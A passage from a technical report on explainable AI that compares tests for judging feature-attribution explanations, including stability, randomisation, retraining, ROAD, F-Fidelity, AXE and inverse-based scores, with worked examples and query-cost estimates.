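The first column is the relevant one for someone choosing an explainer for a particular model. By that measure, stability and sparsity were almost useless, even though max-sensitivity had detected damage in 95.8% of cases.

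These averages are less precise than averages over 1,040 independent combinations would be, because the 20 splits of a dataset share most of their training data and all four model families use the same 13 datasets. An average near zero could also combine positive correlations on some datasets with negative ones on others, but even then, a user who doesn't know which kind of dataset they have can't rely on the proxy.

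### How max-sensitivity can pass one test and fail the other

Both results make sense if max-sensitivity was detecting roughness. Adding noise to a smooth curve makes it jagged, and so does shuffling its values. A small change in the input then causes a large change in the attribution, which is what max-sensitivity measures.

Even the mildest noise in the experiment would have been easy to detect this way. On a straight line through 25 evenly spaced points, neighbouring points differ by about 0.14 of the line's standard deviation. Noise at the 0.5 level raises that difference to about 0.7, making the curve roughly five times as steep. This would explain why max-sensitivity did equally well at every level of damage, while faithfulness correlation and R² did better as the damage increased.

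If this is right, max-sensitivity should fail to detect an explanation that is smooth but wrong. Here are five explanations of a model that computes 4a, with contributions measured from the same arbitrary starting point. Max-sensitivity is calculated where the curve is steepest, with a radius of 0.1. R² weights the five values of a equally and, as in Selbæk and Hammer's method, ignores any constant difference between the curve and the output.

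| Explanation | Contribution at a = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Max-sensitivity (lower is more stable) | R² (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Shuffled | 3, 0, 4, 1, 2 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Reversed | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.4 | −3 |
| Too flat | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Constant | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Max-sensitivity correctly gives the shuffled curve a worse score than the correct one. But it can't distinguish the reversed curve from the correct one, even though the reversed curve has the lowest R² in the table. It also gives better scores to the two curves that are too flat than to the correct one. Scaling attributions to a common length would remove the advantage of small attributions, but max-sensitivity still wouldn't detect that the reversed curve is worse.

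Reversed explanations can occur by accident. While writing their code, Selbæk and Hammer found that, for regression models, the standard LIME software stores two copies of its coefficients with opposite signs. Reading the more obvious copy reversed every explanation and turned a positive R² negative. Like relabelling the features, reversing the signs would not have changed max-sensitivity, because it keeps the distance between any two attributions the same.

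The differences between the four explainers also seem to have had little to do with roughness. When the researchers fitted a multiplier to each feature's curve, R² rose from 0.54 to 0.76 for LIME but only from 0.80 to 0.82 for SHAP. This shrank the gap between them from 0.26 to 0.06, so most of the original gap came from contributions of the wrong size. LIME's contributions were too small, which tends to make an explanation look more stable if the stability score doesn't adjust for size.

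This account is an inference from the experiment's design, since Selbæk and Hammer did not test smooth forms of damage. They warn that the experiment could favour some scores over others, because it damages curves and some of the scores use attributions taken from those curves. Damaging the attributions before turning them into curves might change the scores' ranking. They therefore put more weight on a score's failures than on its successes. Max-sensitivity's 95.8% is evidence that it detects jagged explanations, but there is no reason to expect it to do as well with other errors.

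### Changing the input or the model instead

MetaQuantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, tests evaluation scores by changing the input image or the model's weights rather than damaging the explanation directly. It then runs the explainer again and recalculates the score. A change is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it doesn't. For example, the researchers might multiply the weights by random numbers with a mean of 1, using a standard deviation of 0.001 for a minor change and 2 for a disruptive one.

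They combine four measurements, each between 0 and 1:

- After a minor change, how similar are the scores to the original ones, according to a statistical test?
- After a minor change, how often does each explainer keep its rank?
- After a disruptive change, how different are the scores from the original ones?
- After a disruptive change, how often is the new score worse than the original?

The overall result is the average of the four. A score that always gave the same number would get 1 on the first two and 0 on the other two, for an average of 0.5.

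Over four image datasets, the stability and randomisation families did best and the complexity family did worst. (Randomisation scores measure how much an explanation changes when researchers introduce randomness, for instance into the model's weights.) These are some of the results on ImageNet, where the last two columns cover input and model changes:

| Score | Family | Overall result | Explainers keeping their rank after minor changes | Worse scores after disruptive changes |
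|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion test | Faithfulness | 0.698 | 71% and 72% | 57% and 86% |
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 0.480 | 34% and 33% | 47% and 55% |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Stability | 0.615 | 92% and 90% | 43% and 50% |
| Max-sensitivity | Stability | 0.610 | 94% and 92% | 45% and 2% |
| Gini index | Complexity | 0.636 | 87% and 86% | 65% and 40% |
| Entropy | Complexity | 0.562 | 100% and 100% | 23% and 12% |

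The proxies ranked explainers much more consistently than the faithfulness tests did. Faithfulness correlation, the best detector of damage in Selbæk and Hammer's experiment, was the least consistent here. Entropy ranked the explainers in the same order after every minor change, which shows that it is reliable but not that its ranking is related to faithfulness.

The proxies do less well on disruptive changes. In one of the two tests, max-sensitivity showed the explanation becoming less stable after the disruption in only 2% of cases. It still got the maximum score in that test for giving different scores, because that measurement ignores whether the change is for better or worse.

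Even so, the 2% isn't clear evidence of failure, because changing a model doesn't necessarily make its explanations less faithful. If we randomise the weights of a linear model, gradient times input still gives the exact attribution for the new model. A good faithfulness test should still give it a perfect score, which would lower the test's own score in MetaQuantus. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that scores might not always get worse after a disruptive change. They also advise against relying on any one family, and note that complexity scores may be less informative than faithfulness tests about how an explanation relates to the model.

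### Tests that randomise the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes checking whether the explanation itself, rather than a score, responds to a change in the model. The test replaces the weights in a network's layers with random ones and compares the new attributions with the originals. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so an attribution that stays much the same can't have depended much on that learning.

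Hedström and colleagues use a version that calculates

randomisation score = average over layers of corr(original attribution, attribution after randomising the layer),

where a lower value is better. In their ImageNet tests, this score had an overall result of 0.697, almost the same as the deletion test.

The test is useful alongside stability because it catches explainers that ignore the model. Suppose randomisation turns 4a + 3b + 2c + d into a + 4b + 3c + 2d. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the attribution from A changes from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (1, 4, 3, 2), and the correlation between the two is −0.2. The attribution from C doesn't change, so its correlation is 1 and it fails, though it is perfectly stable. But B also has a correlation of −0.2, because reversing the labels affects both of its attributions in the same way. Requiring an explainer to be stable and to pass this test would still not distinguish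 B from A.

An explainer that returns new random numbers every time also passes easily, since its attributions will be uncorrelated on average, but stability scores would detect it.

A faithful explainer can also do badly on the test. Gradient times input gives any feature whose value is zero a score of zero, whatever the weights are. If the input is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the randomised model is 3a + 4b + c + 2d, the attribution changes from (4, 3, 0, 0) to (3, 4, 0, 0). The correlation between the two attributions is 0.92, compared with 0.6 at (1, 1, 1, 1), only because they share the zeros. This could matter for pictures of handwritten digits, where most pixels are black. Hedström and colleagues cite four groups of researchers who found factors that distort the test's results.

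*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström and colleagues, 2024) introduces a variant based on complexity. It measures how much the entropy of the explanation rises after the whole model is randomised. A larger rise counts as better, because explanations of a trained model should be more structured than explanations of a random one. This variant can catch an explainer that returns random numbers, because the entropy of its output shouldn't rise on average. C also fails, since the entropy of its output stays the same.

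This test compares explanations of two different models, so entropy can provide information about the model. But B would still get the same result as A.

The variant also assumes that training makes explanations simpler. Suppose a model uses all its features equally, and we calculate entropy from each feature's share of the attribution. The faithful explanation of that model already has the highest possible entropy. Randomising the weights can't raise it, so a faithful explainer would fail the test.

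### Stability as a filter for bad explanations

In *Learning to Reject Low-Quality Explanations via User Feedback*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) tested whether stability can identify individual explanations that users should not see. They measured stability by running KernelSHAP ten more times on the same input and averaging the correlation between the original attribution and each new one. This captures random variation in the explainer, not the effect of small changes in the input.

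One study compared several filters on eight datasets, withholding between 1% and 25% of the explanations. The study's own filter was trained on quality ratings and on labels marking which features had wrong scores. On average, it left about 24% fewer low-quality explanations among those it accepted than a stability filter or a complexity filter did, 21% fewer than a faithfulness filter, and 31% fewer than random withholding. These figures imply that filtering by stability or complexity left roughly 9% fewer low-quality explanations than random withholding, and filtering by faithfulness roughly 13% fewer.

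The target in this experiment was quality as a human would judge it. The researchers simulated this judgment by training a random forest to stand in for an expert, and they trained a simpler linear model to make the predictions. They labelled an explanation of the linear model low-quality if its correlation with the random forest's explanation for the same input was below 0.25.

A perfectly faithful explanation could therefore count as bad because the linear model used different features from the random forest. The faithfulness filter's results show how much the target differs from faithfulness. The researchers measured each filter by the chance that it gives a low-quality explanation a worse score than a high-quality one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the faithfulness filter, that chance ranged from 0.42 on credit-card data to 0.86 on data about customers leaving a company.

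In the version of the study discussed earlier, the least stable explanations also count as low-quality, which favors a stability filter. Even so, with LIME explanations, a filter that considered only stability scored just 0.50 on breast-cancer data, 0.55 on sleep data and 0.50 on income data, while the full filter scored 0.64, 0.99 and 0.98. With SHAP explanations and a language model in place of human judges, the stability filter scored 0.52 on the breast-cancer data and 0.59 on the income data.

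Stradiotti and colleagues collected ratings from real people about a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot in soccer, but they did not test a stability filter on those ratings. Their own filter, trained on the ratings, reached only 0.63, which they attribute partly to how subjective the task was.

These results are a reason not to use stability to predict whether people will accept an explanation, but they are weak evidence about faithfulness.

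## What each test costs, and cheaper tests that still consult the model

Even a weak proxy might be worth using if it took much less compute than a faithfulness test. Complexity scores take almost no compute, but measuring stability often takes more than a deletion test.

### Counting model queries

A model query is one forward pass on one input. A gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass, so it counts as 3 queries if we count a backward pass as two forward passes. In the table, c is the number of queries an explainer needs for one attribution.

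| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Complexity score | No queries |
| Stability score | Nearby inputs × c queries |
| Deletion test | One query per deletion step |
| Infidelity or faithfulness correlation | One query per perturbation |
| ROAR | Explainers × deletion levels × random seeds, in full training runs |

The first four costs are for one explained input, and they leave out the original attribution and output.

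Take a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If a deletion test removes 224 pixels at a time, it needs 224 queries. Stassin and colleagues estimated stability from ten nearby inputs, and the cost of doing that depends on the explainer:

- The plain gradient costs 3 queries per attribution, so its stability costs 30.
- Integrated Gradients with 50 steps costs 150 per attribution, so its stability costs 1,500.
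- RISE runs the model on randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output for each. With 4,000 masks, its stability costs 40,000 queries.

With these settings, a stability score takes fewer model queries than the deletion test only for explainers that need 22 queries or fewer per attribution. The queries needed for one RISE stability score are enough to run the deletion test on 178 images.

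A deletion test can also use far fewer steps. Deleting a tenth of the pixels at a time takes 10 queries, fewer than a stability test needs even for the plain gradient. The result is coarser, but so is a stability score from ten neighbours. If 5% of nearby inputs have a drastically different attribution, ten random neighbours will miss all of them 60% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 59 neighbours, which takes 177 queries for the plain gradient and 8,850 for Integrated Gradients.

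Stassin and colleagues used ten neighbours per image to limit the computation, but measuring average sensitivity for one explainer, Poly-CAM, still took about 22 hours with five parallel jobs on a graphics card. Poly-CAM combines activation maps from several network layers and weights each map by running the model on altered images. If the 22 hours covered a full set of 2,000 images, the 20,000 extra attributions were completed at a rate of about one every four seconds.

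Measuring stability also requires access to the model, so anyone who can do it can normally run a deletion test too. An auditor with only a file of attributions can still calculate a complexity score.

### The price of retraining

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks at each of five deletion levels, or 25 training runs per explainer. Their three plain explainers and two controls (random deletion and an edge detector) therefore needed 125 runs per dataset, not counting the smoothed explainers.

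For a rough comparison with deletion, suppose each ROAR training run makes 90 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at 3 queries per image per pass. One run then takes about 346 million queries, and 25 runs take 8.6 billion. The 224-step deletion test takes 448,000 queries for 2,000 images, so ROAR needs about 19,000 times as many. ROAR also needs an attribution for every training image, which would add 5.1 billion queries for RISE.

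Because ROAR takes so much compute, researchers often run it only on small images. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight explainers on CIFAR-10 at five levels with three repeats, which took 120 training runs. It left out ImageNet because that would have required too many runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* also used only CIFAR-10 because of the compute required.

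ROAR can help someone choose an explainer, but even with a larger budget it can't flag a bad explanation of a particular input. According to DFKI's catalogue of metrics, retraining tests measure how informative an explainer's chosen features are on average, and do not directly assess individual explanations. The version from Cai and colleagues, which needs less compute because it retrains only the final layer, has the same limitation.

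### ROAD: better filling instead of retraining

ROAD avoids retraining by filling in each deleted pixel from its neighbours. Some of those neighbours may also be deleted, so ROAD solves for all the missing values together. For example, if a row of four pixels starts with 0.2, ends with 0.8 and has the middle two deleted, ROAD fills them in with 0.4 and 0.6, so that each is the average of the values on either side.

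ROAD needs one query per deletion level, plus the time to solve its equations. Using Hooker and colleagues' five levels in both deletion orders takes ten queries per image. Measuring the stability of Integrated Gradients on one image takes 1,500 queries, enough to run ROAD on 150 images.

The main evidence for skipping the retraining is that Rong and colleagues got similar rankings with and without it. But with only eight explainers, similar rankings can still differ in important ways. If the best explainer dropped to fourth place and the others kept their order, the correlation between the two rankings would be 0.86, slightly higher than the 0.84 that Rong and colleagues found for one of the two deletion orders. Both versions of the test also used the same filling, so any bias in the filling would affect both.

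The way ROAD fills in deleted pixels might contribute to the bias towards blurry maps that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found in it. When an explainer highlights scattered pixels, their mostly intact neighbours can restore them well, so deleting them removes little information. When it highlights a solid patch, the pixels in the middle have no intact neighbours, and the filling loses most of the detail. The method also relies on neighbouring values being similar, which is usually true of pixels but not of columns in a table.

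### F-Fidelity: one fine-tuned model for all explainers

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, keep some training but do it only once:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with up to 10% of their features removed at random. The removals don't depend on any explanation, so they can't reveal the class in the way that ROAR's masks can.
2. For each test input, take the top-ranked features and remove a random half of them, but never more than 10% of all the features.
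3. Record how often the copy's prediction becomes wrong, averaged over 50 random draws. A good explanation should cause a large drop in accuracy.
4. Do the same with the features outside the top group, where a good explanation should cause little change.
5. Repeat for top groups of different sizes, from 5% to 95% of the features.

The limit in the second step keeps the altered inputs similar to those the copy was trained to handle. With 1,000 features, for example, the test removes 50 of the top 100, but only 100 of the top 500.

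An image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 73% to 42% accuracy when a random 10% of the pixels were removed. A fine-tuned copy stayed at 73%.

Zheng and colleagues timed F-Fidelity and ROAR with two explainers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds and ROAR took 7,378. Fine-tuning took 2,925 seconds of the F-Fidelity total, about as long as one retraining, so F-Fidelity saves little time with only one explainer. Each further explainer adds about 550 seconds to F-Fidelity and 3,700 to ROAR. At those rates, ten explainers would take about 8,400 seconds with F-Fidelity and 37,000 with ROAR.

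The ROAR timings seem to include only one training run per explainer. The 25 runs that Hooker and colleagues used would take about 20 hours per explainer on the same hardware, so F-Fidelity's advantage over the full procedure is much larger. F-Fidelity still needs 1,900 queries for an individual image, because it uses 50 draws for each combination of 19 group sizes and two kinds of removal. Zheng and colleagues report that ten draws are enough for robust results, which would reduce this to 380.

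To check the test, they added increasing amounts of noise to an explainer's maps, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. The table shows how well each test recovered that ranking when it removed the top-ranked features. I reversed the signs of the published correlations so that 1 means the correct order and −1 the opposite order. "Random removal" is an earlier method that removes a random part of the top group but uses the original model.

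| Dataset and explainer | Deletion | ROAR | Random removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every case. ROAR ranked the damaged Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 almost exactly backwards. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM and the related LayerCAM highlight solid regions, and adding noise to their maps scatters the deleted pixels, which can harm an image more than deleting one patch. F-Fidelity's result for LayerCAM shows the same problem.

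Random removal without fine-tuning matched F-Fidelity in three of the five cases, so a researcher could often skip the fine-tuning. With an even simpler change, keeping the top-ranked features and removing the others, every method recovered the correct order in all five cases, including plain deletion on the original model. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that keeping the top features gives more sensible results than deleting them.

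Keeping the top features was not enough on a set of boiler sensor readings, where plain deletion had a correlation of only 0.22 with the correct order, ROAR 0.36 and F-Fidelity 0.86. But on text, plain deletion was nearly perfect. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first measuring how much accuracy the original model loses when features are removed at random, and using a simpler test if the loss is small.

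F-Fidelity's main weakness is that it tests the fine-tuned copy instead of the original model. The more features the copy is trained to do without, the less often its predictions match the original's. Fine-tuning also lowered one image model's accuracy on intact pictures from 50% to 47%. Even a copy with the same accuracy may use different features. If the original relies on feature a and ignores its duplicate, e, training with features missing at random makes the copy more likely to use both. A faithful explanation of the original then gets a worse score, as with ROAR. Zheng and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlights similar regions for the original and the copy, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out smaller differences.

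### AXE: predicting the output from similar cases

AXE, the test that Rawal and colleagues propose for tabular data, doesn't alter any inputs. It checks whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

1. For the explained input, take the n features with the largest scores, ignoring signs.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar rows in the dataset.
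3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those rows.
4. Repeat for every input, and report how often the prediction matches the model's actual output.

The input has to be left out of its own list of neighbours, a step the published algorithm doesn't specify. Otherwise, with k = 1 and no ties, every explanation would get a perfect score.

In the diabetes example from the start of the report, AXE compares the patient with five others on the four features that each explainer ranks highest. It gives SHAP a score of 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. Rawal and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the most useful for predicting the model's behaviour. With only five neighbours, though, the scores for SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by a single patient, so the result for one input is coarse.

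AXE needs one model query per row of the dataset, or none if the model's outputs are already saved. The rest of the computation is the search for neighbours. Explanations that pick the same features can share a neighbour model, so a dataset with 20 features needs at most 190 neighbour models when each explanation picks two features (n = 2). With three features the limit rises to 1,140, but there can never be more models than rows.

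Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to deceive explainers. These models use gender or race to classify real cases, but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so those explainers identify a harmless decoy feature instead. The researchers used ten such models for lending and criminal justice to check whether each test scored an explanation naming the protected attribute higher than one naming a decoy.

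AXE was right in all ten cases. A test that measures how much the output changes when the top feature changes slightly was wrong in three, and one that changes the unimportant features was wrong in seven. On one lending model, the top-feature test scored the false explanation higher than the true one (0.148 versus 0.032), while AXE scored the true one higher (1.00 versus 0.68). Stability and sparsity could not have helped identify the false explanation, since shifting importance from gender to a decoy feature changes neither.

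These models are an easy case for AXE, because gender or race alone determines almost every output on real data. A decoy closely correlated with the protected attribute would be harder to catch. If e is an exact copy of a, and the model uses only a, the two features give the same neighbours. An explanation that names e then gets the same AXE score as one that names a, although replacing e would not change the output.

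More generally, AXE uses only the dataset, the explanations and the model's outputs on that dataset, so two models with the same outputs will get the same AXE score for any explanation, even if they use different features. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply AXE to groups of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside. They note that AXE can distinguish models in such a group if their predictions differ, but not if their outputs are identical.

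AXE therefore tests whether the top-ranked features contain enough information to predict the output, not whether the model uses them. That is useful to someone who wants to anticipate the model's decisions, but it could mislead a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with other scores on four datasets, but not with a retraining test.

### Comparing an explanation with its inverse

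A raw deletion score can be hard to interpret, because some inputs give good scores to almost any explanation. Researchers often deal with this by subtracting the score of a random explanation. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, subtract the score of the opposite explanation instead:

quality gap = score of the explanation − score of its inverse.

The inverse of an attribution gives the lowest value to the highest-ranked feature, the second lowest to the second highest, and so on. In the linear model, explainer B's attribution is the inverse of A's. The average drop in output under deletion was 4.0 for B and 6.0 for A, so A's quality gap is 2.0 and B's is −2.0. D gives every feature the same value, so it is its own inverse and has a gap of zero.

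This takes two runs of the underlying test, or 448 queries for the 224-step deletion test. Comparing with one random explanation needs as many queries, but the result depends on which random explanation is drawn.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues tried every possible feature ranking on two small tabular datasets, up to 3.6 million per input. On one dataset, the quality gap ordered 85% of pairs of rankings the same way as the original deletion score. Matching this with random baselines took more than six random explanations, which meant running the test at least eight times, compared with twice for the quality gap.

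The comparison is less favourable to the inverse than it looks. The random method changed the order only because it drew new random explanations for each explanation it evaluated. If a researcher drew them once per input and reused them, the method would subtract the same number from every score for that input, which would preserve the order. Agreement with the original deletion score also can't show that the new score is closer to faithfulness.

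Results from MetaQuantus, the toolkit that checks how scores respond to minor and disruptive changes, are better evidence. On ImageNet, the deletion test's overall result rose from 0.634 with a random baseline to 0.849 with the inverse, mostly because it better distinguished meaningful inputs and models from random ones. This still isn't a comparison with a stronger faithfulness test, and any faults in the underlying test, such as a poor choice of replacement value, also affect the quality gap. Using the inverse made almost no difference for faithfulness correlation, which Eiras-Franco and colleagues attribute to that score's variability between runs.

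A small gap doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. For the model that uses all four features equally, every deletion order gives the same result, so every explanation has a gap of zero, even D, which is exactly right about this model.
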